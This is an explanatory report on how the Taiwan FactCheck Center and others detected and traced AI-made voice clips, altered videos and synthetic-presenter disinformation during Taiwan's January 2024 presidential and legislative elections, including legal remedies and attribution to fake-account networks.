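# The Taiwan FactCheck Center and deepfakes in Taiwan's 2024 presidential and legislative elections

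## The Taiwan FactCheck Center and the January 2024 elections

The Taiwan FactCheck Center (TFC) is a non-profit newsroom in Taiwan that checks disputed claims and publishes its findings. Taiwan elected a president and a legislature on 13 January 2024, after a campaign in which AI-made recordings of candidates circulated for the first time in a national election there. In August 2023 an anonymous sender gave several news organizations a 58-second clip in a voice like that of Ko Wen-je, one of the three presidential candidates. The center's chief executive and three colleagues count it as the first AI forgery of a candidate's voice in their retrospective, *2024 年臺灣與美國總統大選的不實訊息觀察* (邱, 李 and colleagues, 2025). Imitations of a second candidate, Lai Ching-te, followed before the end of the year. Around the time of the vote, AI-generated on-screen presenters read out a false "secret history" of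 the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. The center, a small newsroom, often had to tell the public what was real while the material was still spreading.

### Candidates and results

Lai, Tsai's vice president, ran for the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). The Kuomintang (KMT), which held power for half a century until 2000 and favors closer ties with Beijing, nominated Hou Yu-ih, the mayor of New Taipei. Ko, a former mayor of Taipei, ran for the younger Taiwan People's Party (TPP). In November 2023 the KMT and the TPP tried to agree on a joint ticket. Li recounts in *Seeing is not believing* that they argued over which man should run for president and which should settle for vice president. The alliance failed, and both men ran for president.

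Lai won with 40 percent of the vote, against about 33 percent for Hou and 26 percent for Ko. That gave the DPP a third presidential term in a row. *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election*, by Hung, Fu and colleagues, calls this unprecedented. But the party lost its majority in the 113-seat legislature, where the KMT took 52 seats, the DPP 51 and the TPP eight.

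### The center and its money

Two civic groups, the Association for Quality Journalism and Taiwan Media Watch, started the center as a joint project in April 2018 with NT$500,000 each (about US$17,000). It became a separate registered foundation on 25 December 2020. In February 2023, the foundation employed 15 people, ten of whom worked on fact-checks. The ten included three editors or project heads and a graphics designer. By January 2025, the foundation had 17 full-time staff, who divided their time between fact-checking and teaching media literacy.

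The center's outside credential comes from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), a body at the Poynter Institute in the United States that reviews fact-checkers against a code of principles. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【公告】台灣事實查核中心獲得國際認證* announced the first approval, from 1 November 2018, three months after the center's website went live; no other Taiwanese organization had it then. The network renews its approval after a fresh assessment. Hung (2023), in *Taiwan FactCheck Center*, the assessment before the election, found the center compliant on every point, and Taiwan FactCheck Center's *TFC's IFCN signatory certification renewed for the the fifth consecutive year* (2023) dates the renewal to 30 August, two weeks after the Ko clip appeared. (The assessor, Chen-Ling Hung, is also the lead author of the later study of the campaign by Hung and colleagues, so the two are not independent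 judgments of the center's work.)

The center refuses donations from governments, political parties and politicians. Its published donation lists, *捐款報告*, record NT$2.7 million for 2023, nearly nine-tenths of it from a single foundation set up by the financier George Soros. Soros's foundations gave NT$14.5 million in total between 2021 and 2024, more than half of it in 2022, and then stopped.

Those lists leave out the largest source of income. When the center launched, the Taipei Times (2018) reported that it received no money from Facebook. A year later it joined the third-party fact-checking program of Facebook's owner, now called Meta, and according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's funding statement, *「台灣事實查核中心」接受「開放社會基金會」(OSF)捐款說明*, that work provided half of its yearly income. The center had turned down state money to protect its independence, but it came to depend on a company whose platforms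 carry many of the rumors it checks. This became a problem in January 2025, when Meta's chief, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its partnership with fact-checkers in the United States. In December 2025 the Taipei Times (2025), citing Nikkei Asia, reported that Meta provided nearly half of the center's revenue and Google more than 30 percent. It quoted the center's chief executive, Eve Chiu, as saying she expected that the Meta contract could run out in January 2026. The center was still publishing in May 2026, when its article *網傳「政府補助越南生每月1.5萬元」，是提供各國學生的獎學金，且名額有限* (2026) corrected a rumor about stipends for Vietnamese students.

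### How a claim becomes a report

The center finds suspect material through its own monitoring and receives it from social media platforms and the public. Readers can submit material through a form on the center's website or forward messages to its chatbot on LINE, Taiwan's most used messaging app. LINE chats are private, so the center would see little of what people share there without these tips.

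The Taiwan FactCheck Center chooses the day's claims at an editorial meeting, using the criteria in its checking rules, *查核準則及說明*. A claim must concern public affairs and be something that evidence could show to be right or wrong. The center does not check opinions. It gives priority to claims that have more significance for society, more impact and wider circulation. It usually defers claims it has checked before and monitors those it lacks the means to test.

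The editor-in-chief assigns each claim to a fact-checker, who looks for original documents and interviews at least two sources. The center verifies government data with a non-partisan third party. At least two colleagues then review the draft and must agree with the proposed verdict, and the editor-in-chief makes the final check. At least three people, including a supervisor, must review each report before the center publishes it.

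Besides ruling a claim true or false, the center can find it partly wrong, set out the facts without ruling on them, or conclude that the evidence is insufficient. It reaches that last verdict when a claim has no firm support but nothing directly refutes it. This can happen with an anonymous recording, since there may be no original to compare it with.

The center's rules require it to correct errors in its reports at once and to announce the corrections prominently. It applied both this rule and the one about opinions in a 2022 case. On 24 June, the center rated as false a message about antibiotic residues in Taiwanese grouper, a farmed fish. After a reader objected, the center reviewed the report, decided that the message expressed a personal opinion, and withdrew the verdict. It turned the report into an explanation of how fish farmers use antibiotics and added a note on the change.

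For years the center's reports did not identify the people who spread a rumor, on the principle that it dealt with claims rather than people. Its current rules allow it to name them if it can clearly trace the claim's source, the spreader is a media outlet or an influential public figure (such as a politician, doctor, or internet celebrity), and the rumor harms the public interest. It may print the name, link to an archived copy of the post, or show a screenshot without blurring the account. The rules are undated, so this change may have come after the 2024 vote.

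### Deepfakes and cheap fakes

Li, a research fellow at the center, defined the center's terms in December 2023, a few weeks before the election. A deepfake is a visual or audio file made with machine learning so that the events in it seem real. A cheap fake is made by more conventional means, such as editing a photo, changing the speed of a recording, or presenting old footage in a false context.

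A video that the center debunked in February 2023 is a deepfake in this sense. It was entirely AI-generated and showed a press conference at which the Chinese military's Eastern Theater Command supposedly announced an operation to seize Taiwan. A rumor from October 2023, just after war broke out between Israel and Hamas, is an example of a cheap fake. It used pictures of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, seeing his son off to the army, with a caption that contrasted him with an unnamed Taiwanese candidate who had sent a son to study in America. The pictures were real, but they were nine years old and showed the son leaving for ordinary military service.

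Cheap fakes cost almost nothing to make, and when Li wrote, they were still the most common kind of audiovisual disinformation about the election. Deepfakes were relatively few, and most of them attributed invented statements to politicians, while cheap fakes were often presented as recordings of events such as vote counting.

### The 2023 election law amendments

Taiwan's legislature amended the election laws in May 2023 to deal with deepfakes of candidates, before the first one appeared. The amendments were in the statute book from 9 June. The *總統副總統選舉罷免法* (2023), the act on presidential elections, gives candidates a way to get a deepfake removed (Article 47-3) and punishes those who spread one (Article 90). The act on other public offices has parallel provisions for the legislative elections in Articles 51-3 and 104. The 嘉義縣選舉委員會 (2023), the election commission of Chiayi County, reprinted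 them in its minutes that August.

Removal works in steps:

1. A candidate or prospective candidate learns of a deepfake of themselves on air or online, fills in a form, pays a fee and asks the police for a forensic examination.
2. If the police find a deepfake, the candidate sends their report to the broadcaster or internet platform with a written request, and a copy to the election commission.
3. The company has two days from receipt to act. A broadcaster must stop airing the material, and a platform must restrict access to it or take it down.
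4. The company also has to keep the material, and its data on whoever commissioned the publication, for six months, or longer if the case goes to court.

A company that fails to act faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million under Article 96, and further fines if it still does nothing.

Anyone who spreads falsehoods to get a candidate elected or defeated, in a way that could harm the public or another person, faces up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to seven years if they use a deepfake of the candidate. Acting for profit raises the penalty by up to half and allows an additional fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million. (An explainer by the center misprints the maximum fine as NT$100 million.) Hung and colleagues write that the seven-year penalty also covers creating deepfakes, but Article 90 covers only distributing, broadcasting or otherwise showing them.

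Article 47-3 defines a deepfake differently from the center, as a false depiction of a person's own words or actions, made by computer synthesis "or other technological methods" and convincing enough for others to believe it. The definition does not require machine learning, so a skillful conventional edit might qualify. The seven-year penalty protects only candidates and the main parties to a recall vote. Tsai was not a candidate in 2024, and a synthetic presenter who reads out lies about her depicts nobody in particular, so this penalty does not seem to apply to the "secret history" videos. The ordinary five-year offense could still apply if the videos were meant to sway the vote. *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究* (2023), a study by the Supreme Prosecutors Office (最高檢察署), lists this offense first among the criminal provisions on AI-made falsehoods.

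Timing is the other weak point. The procedure is available only from the formal announcement of the election until the day before the vote. Article 47-3 sets no deadline for the police examination, and the company's two-day deadline starts only after that examination. A fake released on the eve of the vote could therefore lawfully stay online until the count was over.

In its *2024選舉查證筆記第一集* (2023), the first of a weekly series with Yahoo's Taiwanese news site, the Taiwan FactCheck Center noted that legal action against false information often draws accusations of gagging opinion. It argued that law is neither the only remedy nor the first to use, and that a public able to judge information for itself is the more fundamental defense. It took this view partly because fakes were getting easier to make and harder to detect, and ordinary people had little access to detection tools, the software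 that estimates whether a file is genuine. It advised readers not to forward anything doubtful and to send it to the LINE chatbot instead. The center has some stake in this view, since it teaches media literacy and in November 2021 received US$1 million from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, for a three-year media literacy program. Still, the gaps in the removal procedure support its argument.

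### Preparations for 2024

The center already had material from earlier votes when the campaign began. Since 2020 it had gathered its reports on political rumors on special election pages. In 2022 it added an "Election Rumor Playbook", a guide to the rumors voters should expect. Such a guide is possible because election rumors recur. The center published 157 reports on false claims around the 2020 presidential election, the 2021 referendums and the 2022 local elections. Hung and colleagues report that 34 percent of them concerned voting and the count, 17 percent government policy and 9 percent the candidates. On 1 December 2023, six weeks before the vote, the center publicly warned about the usual forms of vote-rigging rumor.

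A playbook is less useful against a new recording of a candidate, because the words may have no precedent and fact-checkers must determine whether the voice is genuine. Before the 2024 election, the center drew up a list of AI experts its fact-checkers could consult in such cases.

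## Testing whether a politician's voice or image was faked

What those experts could determine depended largely on whether anyone could find the genuine recording behind a fake. Broadcasters film most of what a candidate does in public, so fact-checkers can compare a doctored interview with the original. When a voice recording supposedly comes from a private meeting, they can consider only the sound, who sent it, and how likely the politician is to have said those words.

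### The Ko recording

According to Hung and colleagues, the email with the Ko clip reached newsrooms at 8 p.m. on 16 August 2023 and promised Ko's inside story of Lai's visit to the United States. Lai was abroad at the time, on a trip to Paraguay with a stopover in the United States. The sender described the clip as Ko speaking at an internal TPP meeting in the first week of August. That date is odd because Lai's trip had not yet begun.

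The 58 seconds of speech are broken and hard to follow. According to the center's first election notebook with Yahoo, the intelligible parts include remarks that Lai had gone to America for an "interview", that the show there was bigger than Tsai's, and that people could collect 800 for turning out to support him. The Chinese text doesn't specify the currency, because *yuan* (元) can mean Taiwan or US dollars. Chien, in *Bureaus to be on disinformation alert*, took the sum as NT$800, or about US$25. The American technology site 404 Media printed "$800" in *Taiwan Claims Deepfake Audio Is Defaming a Presidential Candidate*, which its readers would take as US dollars, about thirty times as much. Hung and colleagues summarize the clip differently, saying the voice accuses Lai of embezzlement and of deliberately delaying a trade agreement.

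The TPP immediately called the recording a fake. It took the clip to the Investigation Bureau, the investigative agency of Taiwan's Ministry of Justice, on 17 August, according to Focus Taiwan's *TPP reports fake recording of comments by Ko to Investigation Bureau* (2023). The party's denial is weak evidence, since a party would probably deny an embarrassing genuine recording too. The Bureau examined the clip with detection software and concluded on 25 August that it was highly probable that the voice was a deepfake.

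Chien reports that the Bureau's Taipei field office used the software, a platform made by the American company Reality Defender. The company's chief executive, Ben Colman, told 404 Media that he could not confirm who its clients were and that his staff could not see what clients scanned. 404 Media added that it did not know whether the clip was a deepfake. The Bureau had spoken only of a high probability that the file was AI-generated, but a prosecutor later told Chien that the field office had found that it was. None of these accounts gives the software's score or mentions a second test.

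The center has called the clip a fake in several articles, relying on the Bureau's finding. Li, for instance, attributes the judgment that it was "most likely synthesized" to the Bureau. The center is not known to have reached its own verdict in a fact-check. Hung and colleagues write that an unnamed fact-checking organization, which may have been the center, brought in experts and scholars to examine the clip and found it difficult to determine whether it was forged. The television channel TVBS, whose newsroom they interviewed, also hesitated to spread the recording and wanted stricter verification before reporting on it.

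The Taipei District Prosecutors' Office opened an inquiry. When Chien wrote, investigators were still looking for the sender and had not ruled out an "external force", meaning someone outside Taiwan. No later outcome has come to light, so the clip's maker remains unknown.

The center had even less to examine in the case of another recording. Chiu Yi, a former KMT legislator, said that members of the public had told him about an apparently AI-made clip in which someone discussed a KMT-TPP deal pairing Hou with Ko. The clip was no longer online by the time the center mentioned it in the notebook.

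### A recording of Lai attacking his own party

On 18 December 2023 a YouTube channel posted a clip in which a voice like Lai's accused the DPP of corruption, complained of shortages of masks and rapid tests during the pandemic, and alleged a scandal over vaccines. *【謠言風向球】選舉傳言新招! 用AI生成的政治影音 再用假帳號擴散*, by 陳, a reporter at the Taiwan FactCheck Center, describes the clip as 52 seconds long, with the voice narrating spliced news footage. No original existed here either, but the center rated the clip false in a report dated 29 December. It checked whether the source was credible, whether the content made sense, and whether forensic examination showed alteration.

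The channel that posted the recording had 25 subscribers, did not belong to a recognized news outlet or organization, and did not explain where the recording came from, so nobody with a reputation to lose had vouched for it. This proves little about whether the voice was faked, because a genuine leak can also appear on an obscure channel.

The plausibility of the remarks mattered more. The speaker calls himself "Lai Que-de", a pun that turns the candidate's given name into a word for wickedness. *Seeing is not believing (part II)* (Li, 2024) translates it as "immoral Lai". If the speaker was Lai, a presidential candidate was insulting himself and denouncing his own party less than a month before the vote. The center checked Lai's recent public remarks and found nothing similar, and no news organization had reported such an outburst. The lack of press coverage is good evidence against a supposed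 public statement by a leading candidate. It would be weaker evidence against a recording from a closed meeting, which reporters would not have attended.

A fact-checker first listened to the clip and noticed that the voice sounded mechanical, without emotion or variation in tone. The center then ran the file through a detection tool, the Multimedia Forensics Platform (多媒體鑑識平台), which labeled it "tampered". Finally, the center consulted Hsu Chih-chung, then an assistant professor of statistics at National Cheng Kung University, who builds detection tools. After technical tests and comparison, Hsu concluded that the voice was synthetic and not Lai's.

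The tool's "tampered" label is less useful than Hsu's conclusion because the clip combined a voice with edited news pictures, and the label does not specify what had been altered. Hsu's conclusion is about the voice itself, although the center did not publish his measurements. He also thought most listeners would struggle to tell that the voice was an imitation. He found the clip unconvincing because its content was unreasonable, but thought a similar voice discussing a truly contentious subject shortly before the election could have had more effect.

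Another imitation of Lai shows why the center did not rely on software alone. At a workshop in Taipei in July 2024, Li Chih-te, head of the Asia Fact Check Lab, another fact-checking group, described a recording of what sounded like Lai criticizing Tsai. 陳 (2024) reports in *面對AI假訊息挑戰 專家籲工具與人協作的重要性* that a detection platform found no obvious trace of editing and rated the voice as very similar to Lai's. Li's team traced the recording to an account on a Chinese social media platform that had posted falsehoods before. They also heard pops like those a microphone produces, yet the speaker never seemed to pause or breathe. They concluded that the recording was very likely made with AI.

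The same combination of tests does not settle whether the Ko clip was faked. Its sender was anonymous, which is suspicious but also normal for a leak. It is quite believable that a candidate would disparage his rival at a party meeting, and reporters would have had no way to hear him do it. The remaining test is forensic analysis, for which the public record consists mainly of the Bureau's software result.

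### The alliance video

The center had far more material to examine in a 27-second YouTube video from November 2023. The video appeared while the KMT and the TPP were arguing over a joint ticket, and it showed Lai apparently praising the idea to reporters. He seemed to say that both parties represented mainstream opinion and that Hou and Ko would be a good combination whichever of them ran for president. Law enforcement identified the video quickly, and YouTube removed it before it spread widely.

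The Taiwan FactCheck Center searched for phrases from the video's title and soon traced it to live footage of Lai speaking outdoors on 16 November, which several broadcasters, including TTV News and Mirror News, had carried. In the genuine footage, Lai said that neither party represented the mainstream and that the two men would not make a good combination in either order. Whoever made the fake had reversed his meaning by removing the word "not".

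陳, a deputy editor at the center, told the audience at the July 2024 workshop that a detection tool could not give a clear answer on this video. 陳 credits a reverse image search of a still from the video with finding the original interview, but the center's account from the time mentions only the keyword search. The fact-checkers may have used both.

Once they had the original, they could check the fake against it second by second. The picture jumps at 11, 17 and 22 seconds, where the maker had cut it. Lai's lips do not match the words, or are out of sync with them, at 4–7, 10, 13–15, 18, 21 and 23 seconds. Where the maker had changed the wording, the lip movements were left as they were in the original.

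The video also lacked the background noise expected in an open-air interview. Instead there was an unnatural, regular knocking, and the speech overlapped with itself in places. Yu Chia-mu, an associate professor of electrical engineering at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, noted that the voice seemed to come from an enclosed room.

Small differences in vocabulary are perhaps the most telling detail. The original and the fake used different synonyms for "not only" and "no matter", where the wording should have been the same. An editor can cut a "not" out of a recording, but to add a word the speaker did not use there, the editor would have to take it from elsewhere. The center inferred that the maker had edited the picture with ordinary software and produced the voice separately, with an AI model or some other kind of dubbing.

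The experts the center consulted agreed that something was wrong with the voice, but not on how sure they could be of the method:

- Hsu ran the video through a tool he had developed himself. He thought the picture was more likely a cheap fake than a face swap, and said that the voice might have been altered. The picture was poor while the sound was clear, which was suspicious in a single recording.
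- Liao Yuan-fu, a professor at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, could hear that the voice was synthetic. It was pitched too low and its timbre was wrong. But he said that complete certainty would require a spectral analysis, which breaks a sound down into its frequencies.
- Wang Hsin-min, a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, also called the voice AI-made. Even where the words were the same as in the original, it did not fit the lips. It was slightly slower than Lai's real speech, and duller.

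The Investigation Bureau announced that someone had altered the clip with deepfake technology, according to the Taipei Times' *Police probe ‘deepfake’ blackmail scam* (2023). The OECD's *Deepfake Video Targets Taiwanese Presidential Candidate, Prompts Investigation* (2023), an entry in its catalog of AI incidents, lists a news story about the finding from 24 November, eight days after the real interview. The Bureau's description is right for the video as a whole if the voice was synthetic, as Liao and Wang believed, but it obscures that the picture probably needed no AI. The distinction hardly matters to a voter, because the original footage shows that Lai said the reverse. It may not matter much in court either, since the election law defines a deepfake more broadly than the center does.

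Wang thought combining simple editing with a synthetic voice was more troubling than the crude results suggested. Someone who invents a whole speech has to generate the face as well as the voice, and may have to blur the mouth to hide errors, which makes viewers suspicious. Changing a few words in real footage is easier, and most of the speaker's movements still look natural. Politicians' voices are also easy to imitate because there are so many recordings to train a model on.

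### Old footage with new speech

The center used the same comparison method on foreign politicians, whose voices and habits Taiwanese viewers know less well. In December 2023, a video circulated in which China's leader, Xi Jinping, appeared to express great goodwill toward the Taiwanese election. The video was originally satire from a channel that mocked Xi, and in it he invites thousands of Taiwanese village and neighborhood heads to a sauna. Other users reposted it with captions that presented it as support for the KMT and TPP candidates.

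The Taiwan FactCheck Center used a reverse image search to trace the fake to a meeting on 7 March 2018, where Xi had talked about talent and innovation with delegates from Guangdong province. It then found the footage on the Facebook page of the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. At 1 minute 39 seconds, the wall pattern, Xi's tie and badge, the microphone and the cups all matched the fake, and only the face differed. The fake had a white line across the forehead and signs of pasting along the cheeks. Two detection tools also marked the file as tampered, after the comparison had already shown that it was fake.

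The center had no such footage for another Xi video, in which he supposedly rejected all three presidential candidates. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【影像變造】網傳習近平影片「台灣3組總統候選人我都不投」?* (2024) therefore relies on the tests the center had used for the Lai recording. The YouTube account had a history of posting AI images and face swaps, no major news outlet had reported the remarks, and a detection tool labelled the video "tampered". The fact-checkers also saw white lines and shadows around Xi's head and thought the voice didn't sound like his. This evidence makes a reasonable case that the video was faked, but it lacks the direct proof that the 2018 footage provided. The report is dated 12 January, the day before the vote and three weeks after the video was posted.

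The remaining case concerns Rob Wittman, a Republican congressman and vice chairman of the US House Armed Services Committee. From 29 December, Facebook users shared a 20-second clip in which he seemed to endorse Lai and his running mate, Hsiao Bi-khim, and to promise faster arms sales if they won. The clip apparently came from a personal TikTok account. The center searched YouTube for Wittman's name and found the source, a 2 March 2022 interview with the Washington television station WUSA9. In it, Wittman talked about the American economy, Covid and sanctions on Russia. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【影音變造】網傳影片「美國聯邦眾議員軍事委員會副主席魏特曼12月29日受訪公開為台灣某黨總統候選人拉票」?* (2023) matches the fake to two stretches of that interview, 1:47 to 1:53 and 1:59 to 2:12. The fact-checkers identified the stretches by their passers-by. Someone moves quickly past a pillar in the first, and a man in a black suit walks into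 view in the second.

The center's later accounts differ on what the maker did to the picture. Li describes the clip as real footage dubbed with synthetic voices, and says the lips sometimes failed to match the speech. 陳 writes that the maker used AI to alter both the lips and the voice. 陳 also places the check on voting day, but the report is dated 30 December, two weeks earlier. The report supports the description of altered lips, because its fact-checkers compared the mouth with the 2022 footage and found it clearly different, which dubbing alone would not explain. However, they cite no detection tool or outside expert, and they do not say that the maker used AI, a claim that appears only in the later articles.

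### Disputed videos of legislative candidates

Private footage cannot be checked against an original broadcast. Two legislative candidates, Lo Chih-cheng and Hung Sun-han, faced intimate videos that neither the police nor fact-checkers are known to have authenticated or shown to be fake. Lo said the video alleged to show him was a manipulated deepfake, according to Focus Taiwan's *DPP lawmaker claims to have fallen victim to deep fake porn* (2024), and the Taipei Times' *AI Labs reports surge in disinformation* adds that he reported it to the Investigation Bureau. Prosecutors later closed a case on the matter. According to the summary in OECD's *Foreign deepfake video targeting Taiwanese candidate Luo Zhizheng sparks election controversy* (2024), which spells Lo's name differently, they did so because foreign hosting addresses hindered identification and there was a lack of evidence of wrongdoing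 by the outlet that had reported on the video. The summary gives no forensic verdict. Hung and colleagues list both candidates' videos among the campaign's AI-generated fakes, but also write that outsiders found it difficult to tell whether such material was authentic. Police did publish a result of "inconclusive" in an earlier dispute over a video said to show the vice premier, Cheng Wen-tsan, who denied being the man in it. The Taipei Times reported that one detection tool found no sign of a deepfake because the resolution was poor, and another put the probability of one at 65 percent.

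## Tracing the AI-presenter videos about Tsai Ing-wen and Lai Ching-te

In the last weeks of the campaign, videos circulated in which synthetic presenters read out accusations against Lai and Tsai. Tests for faked voices and faces are designed for files that imitate a real person. These presenters did not imitate anyone, so there was no original footage to find and no politician who could deny having said the words. Detection software could at most confirm that a presenter was artificial, which attentive viewers could often see for themselves, but that would not show whether the accusations were true. The center therefore had to check the script and find out who was spreading it.

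A video's claim about a public act is fairly easy to check. In a report dated 19 January 2024, six days after the vote, the Taiwan FactCheck Center examined a video in which a masked newsreader announced that China was declaring an air defense identification zone over Taiwan, where aircraft would have to identify themselves. A scholar who studies deepfakes saw traces of synthesis, and a detection tool labeled the file "tampered". The fact-checkers also searched Chinese government websites and Chinese, Taiwanese and international news media and found no such announcement, which would have discredited the video even if the newsreader had been real. The same text had already circulated in August 2020 and January 2023.

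Official records can rarely confirm or refute accusations about someone's private life. The center could say that nobody had produced evidence for the accusations, but it could hardly prove them false. It learned more by examining the accounts that spread them.

### The mistress video and its 101 accounts

In December 2023 a video with a female host alleged that Lai had fathered children with mistresses. Li writes that the story came from unsubstantiated rumors about a decade old. The host's eyes and lips looked unnatural, and objects in the background had blurred outlines, so the center concluded that she was probably AI-generated.

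In the middle and later part of that month the center looked for accounts that had publicly uploaded, shared or commented on the video on Facebook. It found 101, and 陳 describes what they had in common:

- 98 had published their first public item between 16 September and 1 December 2022, a span of eleven weeks that ended a year before the center's search.
- 94 showed the public nothing except a profile picture.
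- Five had posts, but the photos, captions and hashtags came from other people's Instagram accounts.

The remaining two accounts fit neither of the last two descriptions. According to Li, the profile pictures were also copied, from other users or celebrities.

The center concluded that almost all the accounts were fake. This is plausible because it is very unlikely that 98 ordinary people who disliked Lai would join Facebook within the same eleven weeks, post nothing publicly for a year and then all take an interest in the same video. Ordinary users would have joined over many years, and most would have posted about their own lives. The pattern also suggests that someone prepared the accounts in bulk, long before this video existed.

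The dates are inexact because the center could see when an account first showed something in public, but not when it was registered. For most of these accounts, the first public item must have been the profile picture. Someone could have bought older accounts, emptied them and added new pictures in the autumn of 2022. In that case the accounts would still be fake, though their first owners might have been real people.

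This pattern doesn't show who ran the accounts, because a Chinese agency, a Taiwanese campaigner or a business that sells accounts would leave much the same traces if it had prepared accounts in bulk. Login addresses, phone numbers or payments might distinguish them, but fact-checkers can't get these from public profiles. The 101 accounts are also only those that acted in public, so the count doesn't measure how many people saw the video or shared it privately.

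The center found that such accounts had earlier shared the same rumor in Facebook groups with opposing politics, and rumors favoring different sides in the same group. 陳 thought the purpose might be to harden existing views and set the camps against each other. That is possible, but an operator paid by the post, or one who just wanted the largest audience, might do the same.

Li also cites the Investigation Bureau's account of how the AI videos spread. Uploaders first put them on YouTube, Facebook and other platforms. Several Facebook pages, including some run by people in Cambodia and Myanmar, then boosted them, and they reached local Taiwanese groups that normally discuss entertainment, religion or community affairs. Li does not explain how the Bureau located the operators. If the locations are right, part of the distribution took place abroad, but this does not show who ordered or paid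 for it.

### The informant video

Another video accused Lai of informing for the Investigation Bureau as a student, under a political surveillance program called Spring Breeze (春風). A YouTube account named TrueTJL posted it on 22 December 2023. Three days later, the Bureau called it an AI-generated or deepfake falsehood, referred the case to Taipei prosecutors and asked for the video's removal, according to a news report quoted on Cofacts, a Taiwanese site where volunteers check messages.

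The video accused the Bureau as well as Lai, so the Bureau was not a neutral judge. Its best evidence came from a retired investigator, who denied that the voice on a leaked recording was his and filed a complaint. The Bureau also pointed out that a former division head who supposedly confirmed the story had died years earlier, but this counts against the story only if he was supposed to have confirmed it recently. MyGoPen, another Taiwanese fact-checking site, concluded more cautiously that no substantial evidence supported the video.

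The Bureau traced an internet address to mainland China. The news report connects this address with the YouTube account, but MyGoPen, as reproduced by Cofacts, says it belonged to the server behind a website that carried the video. Someone set up that site on 4 December 2023 and registered its domain through an American company. The address is better evidence than anything the center had on the mistress video because it gives a location, but that is the server's location, and the person who rented the server may have been elsewhere. The Bureau said only that it did not rule out the involvement of a foreign force.

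The center itself traced copies of this video and found eight YouTube channels that uploaded it on 25 December, the day of the Bureau's denial. Three had been created that day. Two were older but had previously posted one video or none. Two more had posted videos years earlier that were unrelated to Taiwanese politics, and an account-lookup site suggested that their owners were foreigners. 陳 inferred that whoever spread the video had used new channels and bought disposable ones. On Facebook, fake accounts uploaded, shared and commented on the video, as they had with the mistress video.

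### How long such a video takes to make

The center also tested how much work these videos required. One of its reporters fed passages from 陳's article into an AI video generator and had a smooth, intelligible video after two minutes. A better one, with a clear storyline, narration, subtitles, varied pictures and a synthetic presenter, took less than 30 minutes, and neither video required any technical skill.

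Many of the tools were free. A user could type in a topic and a few keywords, and the software would write a script, find matching pictures and offer a choice of voices and hosts. Content farms, which mass-produce low-quality material to attract clicks, used to make videos with irrelevant pictures, stiff movements and unnatural voices. 陳 notes that the new tools could quickly correct these faults.

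The test was informal, and the center did not name the software or compare several products. But if one person with no training can make a presenter video in half an hour, the large number of election videos is weak evidence that their makers had a government's resources. Distributing the videos seems to take more preparation, since the accounts behind the mistress video were a year old.

### The "secret history" of Tsai Ing-wen

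邱 and colleagues call the "secret history" the most prominent use of AI to spread rumors before the vote. It began as a document of 318 pages, in which an author using the name Lin Leshu accused Tsai of corruption and sexual misconduct. Ferenczy and Lau (2025), in *From Taipei to Brussels*, date its appearance to December 2023 and put the number of downloads at more than 27,000. (Lau works at Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies Chinese influence operations.)

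The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, traced the document to Zenodo, an open repository for research data, in *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024), published five days after the election. From 2 January, accounts flooded X, Facebook, Reddit, WeChat and TikTok with posts about the document. Someone also sent the link to prominent Chinese-language commentators, apparently hoping they would discuss it.

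A book-length text was an odd choice for social media. Tim Niven of Doublethink Lab said that nobody reads a book that arrives as spam. GIJN's *Lessons from Taiwan’s Resistance to an Election Disinformation Wave* (2024) recounts that researchers soon saw the book was serving as a script for AI videos. The presenters could read out short sections and cite the book as if it were an authority.

ASPI counted at least 490 videos about the document on YouTube between 4 and 10 January. Ferenczy and Lau mention more than 20 versions, including one in Cantonese. Both figures can be right if the operators uploaded the same versions repeatedly. Some hosts looked like newscasters or foreigners, and one was Santa Claus, according to posts about the Taipei Times' report that appear in Newsweek Japan's *China is posting fake videos of president* (2024). The makers evidently did not need viewers to mistake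 the hosts for real journalists.

The political scientist Austin Wang drew attention to the uploads on the morning of 9 January. Taiwan AI Labs, a research organization that uses software to look for coordinated accounts, then examined the channels. According to its *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024), most were created between 5 and 8 January and had posted only these videos. YouTube suspended the channels.

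The center published fewer findings of its own on this campaign. In February 2024, Li called the document a collection of baseless rumors and reported that several fake accounts had been the first to share the AI videos. The comments under the posts were identical and also came from fake accounts. As an example of what such accounts looked like, Li gave the set of 101, but those had spread the mistress video. The center gave no comparable count for the "secret history".

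The center is not known to have fact-checked the document separately. A single verdict on all 318 pages would have been difficult to write, particularly if Ferenczy and Lau are right that the author mixed facts with the rumors, because each claim would have needed its own check. Hung and colleagues think correcting falsehoods one by one was futile here because new ones appeared faster than anyone could answer them.

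### Who was behind the campaign

ASPI judged that the accounts promoting the "secret history" were likely part of Spamouflage, a China-linked network of fake accounts that researchers have followed since 2019. It had several reasons:

- Accounts that attacked Lai and his running mate had taken part in earlier Spamouflage campaigns, against Chinese dissidents among others, and had spread falsehoods about Japan's release of treated wastewater.
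- They tended to post between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Beijing time.
- Operators linked to the network had used Zenodo before, for a document claiming that Covid-19 came from the United States.
- Someone had removed most of the document's metadata, the hidden information about how a file was made, but what remained showed that its author had used WPS, a Chinese word processor that few people use outside mainland China.

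The accounts' history is the strongest evidence, because a new operator could not easily invent it. The posting hours prove little, because Taiwan and Beijing share a time zone and a Taiwanese troll would keep the same hours. The YouTube channels are harder to attribute than the older accounts. Most were days old and had no past campaigns to compare, so their link to the network depends on the material they had in common with it.

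The video software provides a little evidence about who made the videos. The makers edited some of them with CapCut, an app from TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, but many people with no connection to China's government also use it. ASPI matched one host to a portrait that the American company D-ID offers only to paying subscribers, and found that another video appeared to come from Weta365, an app by the Chinese company Mobvoi. Mobvoi's website showed Chinese police using Weta365 for training videos. ASPI inferred possible deeper cooperation with the security services from this, but having the police as a customer is weak evidence of such cooperation.

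ASPI found the same network harassing Lin Ching-yi, a DPP candidate for the legislature. Many accounts replied to her posts, called her shameless and claimed she had used men to advance her career. She lost her seat to the KMT's Yan Kuan-heng.

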